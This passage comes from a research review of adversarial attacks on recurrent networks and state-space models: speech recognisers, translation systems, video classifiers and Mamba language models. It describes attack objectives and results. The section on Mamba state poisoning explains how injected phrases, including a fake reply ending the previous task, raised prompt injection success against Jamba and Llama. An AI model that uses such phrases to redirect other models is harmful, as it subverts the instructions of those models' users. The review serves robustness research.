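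Cheng and colleagues argue that the altered sentences kept their meaning, citing an online sentiment classifier that gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 of them. But a sentence can change its subject completely and remain equally positive or negative. Perplexity under a language model, their measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 102 to 352 for two keywords on one of the news collections.

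Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed testing attacks for this problem in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. A later version of the work, in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), states the criterion that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source while destroying that of the output. It also found that chrF, which measures character overlap, agreed with human judgements much better than BLEU, which Cheng and colleagues had used to compare the original and altered inputs. Some of the successes in the table would not count under the criterion of preserving the source's meaning and destroying the output's.

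Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers because their input consists of discrete words and the number of possible outputs is enormous. Both reasons apply equally to a Transformer, so they don't support the idea that recurrence protects a model. They also found a Transformer harder to attack, with a success rate 17% lower for one keyword. But the Transformer processed parts of words instead of whole words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the LSTM.

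### An attention-based recogniser

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) returned to continuous audio in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacking a recogniser from Google's Lingvo toolkit. The recogniser follows the LAS design, with convolutional and LSTM layers in the encoder and an LSTM decoder with attention. The attacker's loss is the sum of the errors on the target's tokens and does not use CTC.

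They chose 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech and gave each a target sentence of about the same length. In all 1,000 attacks, the transcript matched the target exactly. The recogniser transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake, so it produced the attacker's sentences more reliably than the speakers' own. The attacker has an advantage over the speakers because an attacker can keep adjusting the audio until the transcript is right.

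Qin and colleagues also wanted people not to hear the change. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, and from the original recording they calculated a threshold $\theta_x$ for each frequency below which listeners should notice nothing. The full objective is

$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta),$$

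where $\ell_{\text{net}}$ is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence and $\ell_\theta$ measures by how much the perturbation exceeds the threshold.

Minimising both parts from the start proved difficult, so the first stage ignores masking and looks for a small perturbation that produces the target, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. The second stage removes the limit on individual samples and moves the perturbation below the masking threshold. Every 20 steps during this stage, the program increases $\alpha$ if the attack still works, to make the perturbation less audible. Every 50 steps, it lowers $\alpha$ if the attack has stopped working.

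In a listening test, listeners reported noise in 23% of responses to the altered recordings and 19% of responses to the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of responses to examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners compared an altered recording directly with its original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, so the change was sometimes audible.

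Qin and colleagues' comparison with Carlini and Wagner's older attack is more relevant to recurrence than the masking. They ran the older attack on 100 of the same recordings, and it again succeeded every time. It had been designed for DeepSpeech, an LSTM recogniser trained with CTC, but it also worked on an attention model with recurrent layers in both the encoder and the decoder. In the other direction, *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) adapted the code for Qin and colleagues' attack to run on DeepSpeech.

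This makes it unlikely that Houdini's targeted attack failed because LSTMs resist targeted attacks in general. The simpler explanation is that the 2017 attack was too weak. Some doubt remains because nobody in these studies ran the later attacks on Houdini's recogniser, which has seven bidirectional LSTM layers.

The five successful attacks do not show what would happen with a classifier that decides from its last state alone, because all five targets gave the gradient a path back to early inputs that skipped most of the recurrent steps. The film-review classifier averaged over all words, DeepSpeech had an output at every frame, and the translation, summarisation and Lingvo models used attention. The argument from vanishing gradients is strongest for networks without such a path.

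### Access, noise and playback

All of these attacks assume white-box access, apart from a few trials of Houdini examples on Google's voice app. This follows from the argument, which is that anyone who can unroll the network can compute its gradient. The argument doesn't cover whether examples made on one recogniser work on another.

The perturbations can also be fragile. Carlini and Wagner report that random noise too weak to change the transcripts of ordinary recordings was enough to destroy the target transcript. An attacker can make an example more robust by optimising over many random versions of the noise, but the perturbation becomes louder. Surviving noise at −30 dB required a perturbation about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude, and surviving MP3 compression required one about 15 dB louder.

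None of the 2018 examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Qin and colleagues tested this problem in simulated rooms, which add echoes to the audio. Examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded 0% of the time in these rooms, as did Qin and colleagues' own examples with inaudible perturbations. When they optimised the perturbation over 1,000 random room layouts, it succeeded about 63% of the time in new rooms, but listeners heard noise in every example, and the examples still did not work fully over the air.

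Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, succeeded on a small scale against DeepSpeech with audio played through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. They used two four-second music clips and three short phrases, such as "hello world", and for each of the six combinations they found a perturbation that worked in all ten trials. The perturbations were loud, and the music had between 1.05 and 22 times their power. In a listening test, between 32% and 56% of participants noticed something abnormal, but nobody heard the target phrase.

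Yakura and Sakuma's attack on DeepSpeech suggests that methods for images can be applied to it, although they write that such methods are "not applicable" because the model depends on time. Their attack computes the gradient of the recogniser's loss and averages it over simulated echoes and noise, as earlier researchers had averaged over changes in lighting and angle to make adversarial images that still work when photographed. For audio, they added recordings of echoes from real rooms, background noise, and a filter that kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. These additions deal with the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, not the LSTM.

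## The view that a carried state gives attackers an extra opening

Some researchers think recurrence helps attackers, because a disturbance to the hidden state at one step can affect every later step. Attackers could alter only a few moments of the input, alter the early input and let the state carry the effect forward, or compute each change as the input arrives, without knowing what comes next. These attacks work only if the disturbance lasts, which depends on how the network updates its state.

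### How long a disturbance lasts

Take the linear recurrence $s_t = a s_{t-1} + x_t$ and suppose the attacker adds $d$ to a single input. The state changes by $d$ at that step, and $n$ steps later the difference is $a^n d$. For $d = 0.1$ this gives:

| Factor $a$ | Difference after 10 steps | Difference after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.011 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.98 | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
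| 1.2 | 0.62 | 910 |

A disturbance that fades can still help an attacker who repeats it. If each step multiplies the existing difference by 0.98, adding 0.1 at every step makes the difference approach 5, fifty times the effect of a single addition.

A tanh limits the growth but can make the effect permanent. The single neuron described earlier, $s_t = \tanh(1.25\,s_{t-1} + x_t)$, settles near 0.71 or −0.71. If it starts at 0, an input of 0.01 at the first step moves it to about 0.71 within 30 steps, and an input of −0.01 moves it to about −0.71. Once the neuron has settled, an input of that size hardly moves it. An early disturbance can therefore have a larger effect than a late one if it arrives before the network has settled.

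Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the attack as a control problem, with the disturbance as the control input. They bound the distance between the network's disturbed and undisturbed states. This bound grows linearly with the network's sensitivity to its input but exponentially with its sensitivity to its own state, so the state weights matter more for how far an attacker can move the state.

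They also give a condition under which the two states keep moving apart after the disturbance has stopped. For a single tanh neuron, the weight times the slope of tanh must exceed 1 for every state between −1 and 1. No weight satisfies this, because without input the product at a state of 1 never exceeds about 0.45. The same problem affects every tanh network, because its states can't leave the range from −1 to 1 and so can't move apart forever. The condition can still hold over part of the range, and there a small gap widens by itself. For the neuron above, this happens while the state before an update is between about −0.38 and 0.38, which puts the state after it between about −0.45 and 0.45.

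### Altering a few frames of a video

In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) tested whether a disturbance spreads through the state of a trained network. They attacked classifiers that recognise actions in UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos showing 101 kinds of activity. A convolutional network turned each frame into features, and a recurrent network processed the features of 40 frames in order.

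If $X$ is the video, $E_t$ the change to frame $t$, and $p_y$ the probability of the correct label, the attack looks for

$$\min_E\ \lambda \sum_t \|E_t\|_2 - \ln\big(1 - p_y(X + E)\big).$$

The second part lowers the probability of the correct label. The first part penalizes the overall size of the change to each frame, which tends to reduce some of those changes to zero, much as the penalty in Seq2Sick left most words unchanged. The remaining changes were concentrated in the early frames and had almost disappeared by the last 20. Gong and Poellabauer had found the opposite pattern in their speech classifier, where only the end of the clip had a noticeable gradient. The difference may arise because the video classifier produced a label at every frame, so an early change could affect more labels.

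Wei and colleagues then restricted the attack to the first few frames:

| Frames altered, out of 40 | Videos misclassified | Average change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The changes are presumably on the usual scale of pixel values from 0 to 255, so even the largest is hard to see.

The frame-by-frame labels are the most direct evidence that a disturbance spreads to later frames. In four examples, Wei and colleagues altered only the first eight frames, and the classifier kept mislabelling unaltered frames long afterwards. In one example, it labelled the last four frames correctly again. They conclude that a disturbance "cannot propagate forever", which is expected if the factor is a little below 1.

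They also compared three recurrent networks with a version that simply averaged the frame features. The recurrent networks were a simple one, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates. This time the attack altered the first 20 frames. Each row of the table shows the network for which they made the perturbation, and each column the network on which they tried it:

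| Made for | Averaging | Simple recurrent | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 71.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| LSTM | 76.8% | 84.1% | 100% | 97.1% |
| GRU | 66.7% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Averaging | 87.3% | 84.1% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that longer memory helps a disturbance spread and makes LSTMs and GRUs easier to attack. Their best support is in the last row, where perturbations made for the averaging network fooled the LSTM more often than they fooled the averaging network itself.

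However, the differences may amount to only a few videos. The percentages in each row match counts out of 62 to 69 videos, which suggests small samples. If so, the gap between 96.8% and 87.3% is six videos. The paper also gives no error rates for unaltered videos, so the LSTM may have misclassified some of them even without the attack.

An average over 40 frames is also easy to move when the attacker controls half of them. Altering one frame would have been a better test, because a single frame contributes only a fortieth of the average, but Wei and colleagues don't report that result for the averaging network.

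Attacks that alter a single frame can also succeed without recurrence. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% from altering one frame of the input to I3D, a convolutional network that processes many frames together and carries no state. The attacker could choose the most influential frame and distort its geometry, while Wei and colleagues had to use the first frame and could only add small changes to pixels, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. The result still shows that a network can spread the effect of one frame without a carried state.

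### Computing each change from the current state

The speech and video attacks that optimise the whole perturbation need the complete input in advance. Deka and colleagues wanted to compute the change to each input as it arrives. Their attacker knows the network's weights, its current state $h_k$ and the current input $x_k$, but no later inputs.

They choose a function $V(h)$ that is small when the state is in the region belonging to the correct class and grows as the state moves away from it. If $f(h_k, x_k)$ is the network's state update, the change to the current input is

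$$d_k = \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_h V(h_k)^\top\, \nabla_x f(h_k, x_k)\big).$$

The derivative $\nabla_x f$ describes how the current input moves the state, and $\nabla_h V$ describes which movements of the state lead away from the correct class. Multiplying the two shows whether to raise or lower each component of the input. The rule resembles FGSM applied to a single state update. Earlier changes to the input still matter, because they helped determine the state from which the next change is computed.

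The method differentiates only one update at a time, so it avoids the long product of matrices behind the vanishing-gradient argument, and the attacker doesn't need a gradient from the end of the sequence. This makes early changes to the state easier to compute, but it doesn't make them last longer, and later updates can still erase them.

Deka and colleagues tested the approach on several classifiers, including a simple recurrent network with 56 hidden units that read images of handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. The network classified 96% of unaltered images correctly. Changing each pixel by up to 0.05 lowered its accuracy to 61.34%, and changes of up to 0.1 lowered it to 29.76%. Changes of up to 0.3 lowered it to 10.29%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

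An attack on a GRU that recognised activities from motion sensors succeeded more often on some activities than on others. Among recordings the network had classified correctly, the attack caused errors in all those of sitting and standing, but in only 20.97% of those of lying down. It could also turn sitting and standing into each other, at rates of 97.73% and 100%, but could turn almost nothing into lying down. The geometry of the classes seems to matter at least as much here as how the state carries a disturbance.

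They also attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews, replacing words in a single pass from beginning to end, but they show only two examples and give no success rate. In the first, "really bad" became "really fantastic", so the new classification wasn't entirely wrong.

The attacker loses the ability to plan ahead, because each change is the best one for the current step even if a different change would put the state in a better position for later steps. Deka and colleagues compared their rule with a disturbance optimised over a whole sequence, using a network with only two hidden units that classified sine waves by their period. In the example shown, both methods made the network give a wrong answer with more than 94% confidence, and the two disturbances changed sign at about the same times. One example on a two-unit network is weak evidence about larger networks, and they made no such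 comparison on the digits or the sensor data.

### Interfering with live speech

The attacker in the control experiments sees the current input and changes it before the network processes it. Someone who plays noise near a microphone is in a worse position, because the sound they have just heard has already reached the recogniser. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, include this delay in the problem. If processing takes $d$ steps, the added noise at time $t$ can depend only on earlier sound:

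$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

An attacker who waits hears more of the speech but has less of the recording left to alter, and by the end can change nothing. In attacks that prepend a fixed sound to speech, the attacker chooses the sound before anyone has spoken, when they know nothing about the speech but can still add noise anywhere.

Gong and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognised ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", in one-second clips. The attacker could submit clips and see the classifier's confidence but not its weights. The attacker added five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, and could choose only their timing.

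They first used a slow search, with access to the complete clip, to find good times for the bursts. They then trained a second network to imitate the results. It had convolutional layers followed by three LSTM layers. Every 0.01 seconds, it updated its estimates of the burst times from the sound so far, and it emitted each burst as soon as the estimated time arrived.

With the loudest noise, the live attack changed the classifier's answer in 43.5% of clips, compared with 90.5% for the search that had access to the whole clip. At most of the volumes tested, the live attack's success rate was 30% to 50% of the search's. In one example, the estimates settled only after half of the spoken word had passed, when the attack had already played three of its five bursts.

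The drop from 90.5% to 43.5% probably overstates the effect of not having future audio. On average, the bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the times the search had chosen. When the second network had the entire clip, its estimates were still off by 0.1091 seconds. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation, partly because the search gives different results on different runs. A network that imitated the search better might close much of the gap without receiving any more of the clip.

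This experiment only weakly supports the idea that a carried state helps attackers, because the classifier under attack was convolutional. The attacker used the LSTM to remember the speech so far. The result shows that an attacker doesn't need future input, but not that a recurrent classifier would be an easier target. Gong and colleagues also added the noise digitally and did not model how sound changes as it travels through a room.

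### Erasing the state of a Mamba model

The attacks on video and sensor data try to plant a disturbance in the state and keep it there. The hidden state poisoning attack by Le Mercier and colleagues instead uses a short phrase in the middle of a document, which is supposed to make a Mamba model lose what it stored from the earlier text.

Unrolling a Mamba layer's linear update over $L$ further tokens gives

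$$h_{t+L} = (A_{t+L} \cdots A_{t+1})\,h_t + \sum_{j=1}^{L} (A_{t+L} \cdots A_{t+j+1})\,B_{t+j}\,x_{t+j}.$$

The first term contains everything the model kept from the earlier text. If no entry of the diagonal matrices $A_{t+1}, \dots, A_{t+L}$ exceeds $\rho$, that term shrinks to at most $\rho^L$ times its original size. With $\rho = 0.3$ and six tokens, the remaining fraction is at most $0.3^6$, or about 0.0007.

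The newest token's contribution doesn't shrink, because no later matrix multiplies it. If its size is $m$, the old state is smaller than this contribution as soon as

$$L > \frac{\ln(\|h_t\|/m)}{-\ln \rho}.$$

Suppose the old state is ten times as large as the new contribution. With $\rho = 0.3$, two tokens are enough, but with $\rho = 0.9$ it takes 22.

In Mamba, erasing and writing go together because the step size $\Delta_t$ controls both. For a single component of the state with $A = -1$, the update is

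$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta_t})\,B\,x_t.$$

With a step size of 0.02, the model keeps 98% of the old state and gives the new input a weight of 2%, while with a step size of 1.2 it keeps 30% and gives the new input 70%. The step size depends on the token, so someone who chooses the tokens has some control over how much the model forgets.

The derivation also applies to ordinary text, which shrinks the old state because every entry of Mamba's transition matrix is below 1. At a factor of 0.98, about 360 tokens shrink the state as much as six tokens at 0.3. An attack differs in its speed, and the bound does not show whether a trained model's vocabulary contains tokens that shrink all the important components quickly. In Mamba-2, state components are grouped into heads, and all the components in a head share one factor. A single small factor therefore erases a whole head,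 but the attacker has to achieve this in many heads at once.

### Results on language models

Le Mercier and colleagues tested the effect with 120 research paper abstracts averaging about 261 tokens. Each prompt contained one target abstract, then either one of seven short phrases or no phrase, then six unrelated abstracts. The model then answered two true-or-false questions about the target. An accuracy of 50% or less, no better than guessing, scores 0, while 75% scores 0.5 and 100% scores 1.

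They compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training data. They also tested SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer trained to follow instructions, and several other models:

| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Lowest score with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.017 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 |
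| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 |

(The prompts for Mamba-2 and Nemotron also included a reminder to remember the target abstract.)

On average, the phrases lowered Mamba's score by 62%, but the score was already near the bottom of the scale. Mamba's accuracy fell from about 62% to 54.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The effect is unlikely to be noise, since five of the seven phrases caused statistically significant drops of 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

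Pythia is a poor control for the same reason. It answered about 52% of the questions correctly without any phrase, so its score had almost no room to fall. Le Mercier and colleagues recognised this problem and added SmolLM3, which scored at least 0.983 with every phrase. They conclude that the architecture explains the difference, because Pythia and SmolLM3 are both Transformers and neither was affected, despite scoring near the floor and at the ceiling respectively, while Mamba got worse.

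Jamba's results undermine that conclusion. Seven in eight of its mixing layers are Mamba layers, yet its score never fell below 0.992. Jamba and SmolLM3 are both capable, instruction-trained models and Mamba-2.8b is not, so training may explain SmolLM3's resistance just as well as its lack of recurrence does. Jamba's few attention layers may also recover what its recurrent layers lose. A fair test would need a capable, instruction-trained model with only Mamba layers, but Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no open one of comparable size.

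Jamba's score fell to zero on one input, a string containing a special control token. Pythia's score also fell to zero on this string, although Pythia has no recurrent state to erase. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore don't count Jamba's result as clear evidence of state poisoning.

Nemotron has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers. Six of the seven phrases left its score the same or slightly better, and the seventh lowered it from 0.892 to 0.683, or from about 95% correct answers to 84%. The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2 itself, so Le Mercier and colleagues tried 95 others, of which 37 gave a score of zero. But Mamba-2's starting accuracy was only 56%, and with 240 questions the standard error is about three percentage points, so some of the 37 zeros could be chance results just below 50%.

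A phrase could also lower accuracy because the model follows an instruction to forget, rather than because the phrase erases its state. Such instructions can't explain the whole effect, since in a larger set of phrases, one without any instruction to forget lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for a nearly identical phrase that mentioned deletion. But a phrase could still confuse the model in some other way without erasing much of the state, for example by making it treat the document as finished.

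Evidence from inside the model is inconclusive. After six specially chosen tokens, the state of Mamba's first layer pointed in almost the same direction whether or not other text had come before. Yet most inputs chosen to have this effect did less damage than the plain English phrases, so erasing the first layer's state is not enough. Le Mercier and colleagues point to a second stage in layers 28 to 37, where a larger output after the phrase went with a lower score. They report a correlation of −0.97 for layer 29.

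The numbers in their tables don't support such a strong correlation. They give values between −0.10 and −0.40, depending on the instructions in the prompt, because the phrase with the largest output did little damage. Le Mercier and colleagues describe a decoding error that can cut the first letter off the answers to this phrase, so that "True" becomes "rue" and is marked wrong. With that error, the phrase would score zero and the correlation for one version of the prompt would be −0.97, so the published figure probably dates from before they corrected the scores. However, a search for inputs that maximised the output of layer 29 found one that lowered the score to 0.117, so the layer may still play a part.

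The best evidence that the problem affects larger models comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text a model is processing. Putting similar phrases before the hidden instructions raised the attack's success rate against Jamba from 49% to 74.3%. The phrases also raised the rate from 40.3% to 51% for a Llama Transformer with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% for one with 70 billion.

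Those phrases combined several tricks, including an explicit instruction to ignore the earlier text, which backfired on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues consider a fake reply that seems to end the previous task the most important component for state poisoning. Used alone, it multiplied the success rate by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama. So a Transformer can be just as susceptible in relative terms, and Jamba's extra vulnerability may have little to do with its recurrent state.

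*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) reports much larger effects. A gradient-guided attack lowered the largest factor in Mamba's transition matrix from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy fell by 42 to 53 percentage points on tasks including recall, mathematics and programming. After six tokens, about 0.1% of the old state would remain with a factor of 0.32, compared with 89% with a factor of 0.98.

This would strongly support the contraction mechanism, but it comes from a single-author preprint whose account of memory is hard to reconcile with its numbers. The preprint describes a normal memory of millions of tokens, but a constant factor of 0.98 per token leaves less than a hundred-millionth of the state after 1,000 tokens. Bonetto explains that the million-token figure is a loose upper limit and that the practical range is below about 1,000 tokens. The main aim of both the preprint and *CLASP* (Le Mercier,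 Demeester and Develder, 2026) is to detect such attacks from the model's internal activity.

### When forgetting helps and when it hurts

The contraction that lets an attacker erase a state also makes the attacker's earlier changes fade. If the coefficients stay the same, a change to an early input reaches the final state through the same product of matrices as that input's genuine content. A network that forgets quickly is therefore easier to disturb through its late input than through its early input.

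Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that an input's influence on a later output decays at least exponentially with distance when all the transition factors lie between 0 and 1. They measured this influence in Mamba models of several sizes and found exponential decay both before and during training.

They also trained models to classify small images of 32 by 32 pixels, presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels with the classification at the end. Replacing part of the sequence with a heavily corrupted version showed how much its position mattered. The table gives accuracy in percent with random noise on 32 pixels at the start or the end:

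| Model | No noise | Noise on first 32 | Noise on last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| RWKV (recurrent) | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| H3 (state space model) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

Noise in the last 32 pixels, the bottom row of the image, reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The model can't have reached 67.4% accuracy from that row alone, so the noise must have disrupted its use of the other 992 pixels. The noise may have made the model erase information about those pixels from its state, or it may have added a large random term to the state. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. H3's accuracy fell much less, so a linear state update doesn't by itself make a model this fragile.

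Wang, Cai and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but the noise was random. An attacker who optimised the noise could presumably have a larger effect, including at the start of the sequence, where random noise had almost none.

In a network with fixed transition factors, an attacker's changes would fade at the same rate as the genuine content. Mamba and the LSTM calculate their factors from the input, which lets an attacker influence the rate. The attacker can try to keep the factors high after planting a disturbance, or push them low to erase what came before. For example, six steps with a forget gate of 0.3 would leave 0.07% of an LSTM's old memory on the direct path. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test LSTMs, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could hold a trained LSTM's gates that low.

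How much an attacker gains by erasing the state also depends on when the model uses it. A language model that answers a question about an earlier passage must keep information about the passage until the question arrives, and a classifier that decides at the end of a recording must keep information from the whole recording. If an attacker erases the state of a streaming recogniser like Mozilla's DeepSpeech halfway through a sentence, the earlier character probabilities don't change, and the network loses only context for the sounds that follow.

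## Is recurrence the weak point, or another part of the recogniser?

When an attack succeeds on a recogniser that contains an LSTM, the cause may be the audio processing, the encoder, the attention or the rule for ending a transcript rather than the LSTM. To tell these apart, researchers need models that differ in only one part. Lu and colleagues came close to this in 2021 by attacking LAS, RNN-T and CTC models that all had the same type of encoder, a Conformer without recurrent layers.

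### Three decoders behind one type of encoder

Their attacks used universal perturbations. For each model and each target text $y'$, they looked for a single four-second sound $\delta$ that would make the model output $y'$ for any recording. If $\mathcal{T}(\delta, x)$ is the recording $x$ with the sound applied, the problem is

$$\min_\delta \sum_{x} \ell\big(\mathcal{T}(\delta, x),\, y'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

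where $\ell$ is the model's training loss and the sum runs over the training recordings in LibriSpeech. They either added the sound to the first four seconds of the speech or prepended it.

The simplest target was an empty transcript. The table gives the success rates on 2,620 clean test recordings, with the peak of the sound as a percentage of the speech's peak:

| Model | Added: success | Peak | Prepended: success | Peak |
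|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 99.35% | 41% | 99.54% | 3% |
| RNN-T | 14.66% | 200% | 41.18% | 67% |
| CTC | 3.28% | 200% | 1.26% | 58% |

Most of these sounds are very loud. Lu and colleagues were not trying to hide them and allowed the full range of 16-bit audio. When the added sound's peak is twice that of the speech, a person might not understand the first four seconds either. The success rate of the prepended attack on RNN-T also fell with loudness, to 28.63% when they limited the sound's peak to about 24% of the speech's and to 3.32% at about 12%. LAS was vulnerable to a much quieter sound.

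The baseline was four seconds of silence prepended to the speech. This raised the word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9% for LAS and from 2.6% to 4.5% for RNN-T, but left it at 3.6% for CTC. Silence did far less damage than the attack, but the three models ranked in the same order in both tests, so part of the difference between them may come from how well each handles a long stretch before the speech starts.

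Comparing RNN-T with CTC shows the effect of adding an LSTM prediction network and a joint network. LAS and RNN-T have the same type of LSTM, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing frame-by-frame alignment with attention. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect, because Lu and colleagues trained each model with its own loss, so the encoders share a design but not their weights. They also never replaced the LSTM with another network that does the same job.

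They attribute the weakness of LAS to its attention mechanism. In the example they plot, the attention weights stay on the beginning of the audio, where the attacker's sound is. The decoder outputs the target text and then the end marker without attending to the rest of the recording.

Against RNN-T, the added sound mostly failed on recordings longer than four seconds, presumably because it left the later frames untouched. The prepended sound worked about equally well at every length. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepended sound drives the decoder into "bad RNN states", but they did not examine the states.

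### What the LSTM could have contributed

The hypothesis has a problem with the empty target. The prediction network reads only tokens, never blanks. An empty transcript has no tokens, so the LSTM stays in the state in which it starts every recording. The probabilities of an empty transcript are

$$P_{\text{RNN-T}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{blank} \mid t, 0), \qquad P_{\text{CTC}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\text{blank}), \qquad P_{\text{LAS}} = P(\text{end} \mid x).$$

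In the first formula, the prediction network contributes the same vector for any audio, so the attacker's sound can change the probabilities only through the Conformer encoder. The encoder's self-attention connects the prepended frames to the speech. LAS also depends little on recurrence here, because its decoder outputs the end marker after one LSTM update.

The formulas also suggest why it is so easy to make LAS return an empty transcript. The attacker only has to make LAS choose the end marker first, whereas the other two models must choose the blank at every frame. Suppose a recording produces 250 encoder vectors and the attack raises the blank's probability to 0.99 at each. The probability of an empty transcript is then $0.99^{250}$, or about 8%. If the attack instead raises the probability that LAS chooses the end marker first to 0.99, the probability of an empty transcript is 99%.

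This still leaves the gap between RNN-T and CTC to explain, since both need a blank at every frame. One possible explanation is that the prediction network's state is out of date rather than corrupted. Halfway through a normal recording, the prediction network has processed about half the text. If the model misses the opening words, the joint network combines a late frame with the vector for an empty transcript, a combination that contributes little in training. The model may then keep outputting blanks. A CTC model has no output feedback, so it can't get stuck in this way.

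If that is right, the weakness comes from output feedback, and a Transformer would be no safer than an LSTM as a prediction network. Neither would receive new input until the model produced a token.

A second target text, "thank you", contained tokens for the LSTM to process. The prepended attack succeeded on 35.65% of recordings with RNN-T, 99.92% with LAS and none with CTC. So RNN-T was slightly harder to attack when the target changed the LSTM's state than when it didn't. This doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out a role for the state.

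Longer targets were much harder to produce, even with LAS. Prepended sounds produced "to be or not to be" for 66.87% of recordings, but "to be or not to be that is the question" for only 1.57%. Lu and colleagues also noticed that the sounds contained speech-like noises resembling the target. The attack on LAS may therefore both make the encoder detect some words and make the decoder stop after them.

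### Untargeted attacks

An earlier universal attack did succeed on a recogniser with a recurrent layer and CTC. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech by adding a single sound, about nine seconds long, to recordings. The attack succeeded on a recording if the character error rate between the original and new transcripts exceeded 50%, whatever the errors were. To build the sound, they went through 5,000 recordings one by one, and whenever the current sound failed on a recording, they computed the smallest further change that would make it succeed and added that to the sound.

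The resulting perturbation ruined the transcripts of 89.06% of unseen recordings, though its peak was only about 2.4% as high as the speech's. Random noise with the same peak limit was much less effective. DeepSpeech carries an LSTM state through the audio, so this result alone would fit the view that recurrence is the weak point.

However, when Lu and colleagues ran the same type of attack on their three models, the order reversed. The word error rate on clean test recordings rose to 76.0% for LAS, 87.5% for RNN-T and 106.1% for CTC. (Inserted words can push the rate above 100%.) The CTC model did worst, although it has no recurrent part and no output feedback. A universal sound can evidently cause heavy damage even when the model has no recurrent state. A model that is hard to force into producing a chosen transcript may also still be easy to disrupt.

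The two goals differ more than one would expect from the error rates. In Lu and colleagues' example, LAS turns "I really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said" into a much longer, mostly nonsensical sentence that still contains "himself", "better" and "anything else he said". An attacker who wants an empty transcript has to remove every word.

### LSTMs and Transformers under the same attacks

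Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared two LAS-type models trained on the same recordings, one built from LSTMs and the other from Transformers. They then used each model's encoder on its own as a CTC model. Each CTC model has the same encoder weights as its LAS counterpart, which is a tighter control than using two encoders that share only a design.

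They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings, making a separate perturbation for each. The last column gives the average level of the noise relative to the speech, converted from decibels:

| Model | Target sentence produced | Noise level |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, LAS | 66% | 20% |
| LSTM, CTC | 91% | 7% |
| Transformer, LAS | 100% | 1.4% |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 1% |

Here the LSTMs look more robust, since the attack needed several times as much noise and still failed on some recordings. But under PGD, an untargeted attack, the LSTMs had higher error rates than the Transformers. Olivier and Raj found the contradiction hard to explain. Running only one of the two attacks would have led to a conclusion about recurrence that the other contradicts.

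LAS was also harder to attack than CTC in this experiment, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found with targeted universal sounds. The two results are compatible because attention that can focus on the first few seconds and ignore the rest greatly helps an attacker who controls only those seconds, but matters much less to one who can adjust the whole recording. Attention is therefore a weak point when the attacker controls only the opening seconds, but the LAS results don't show that it makes a recogniser fragile in general.

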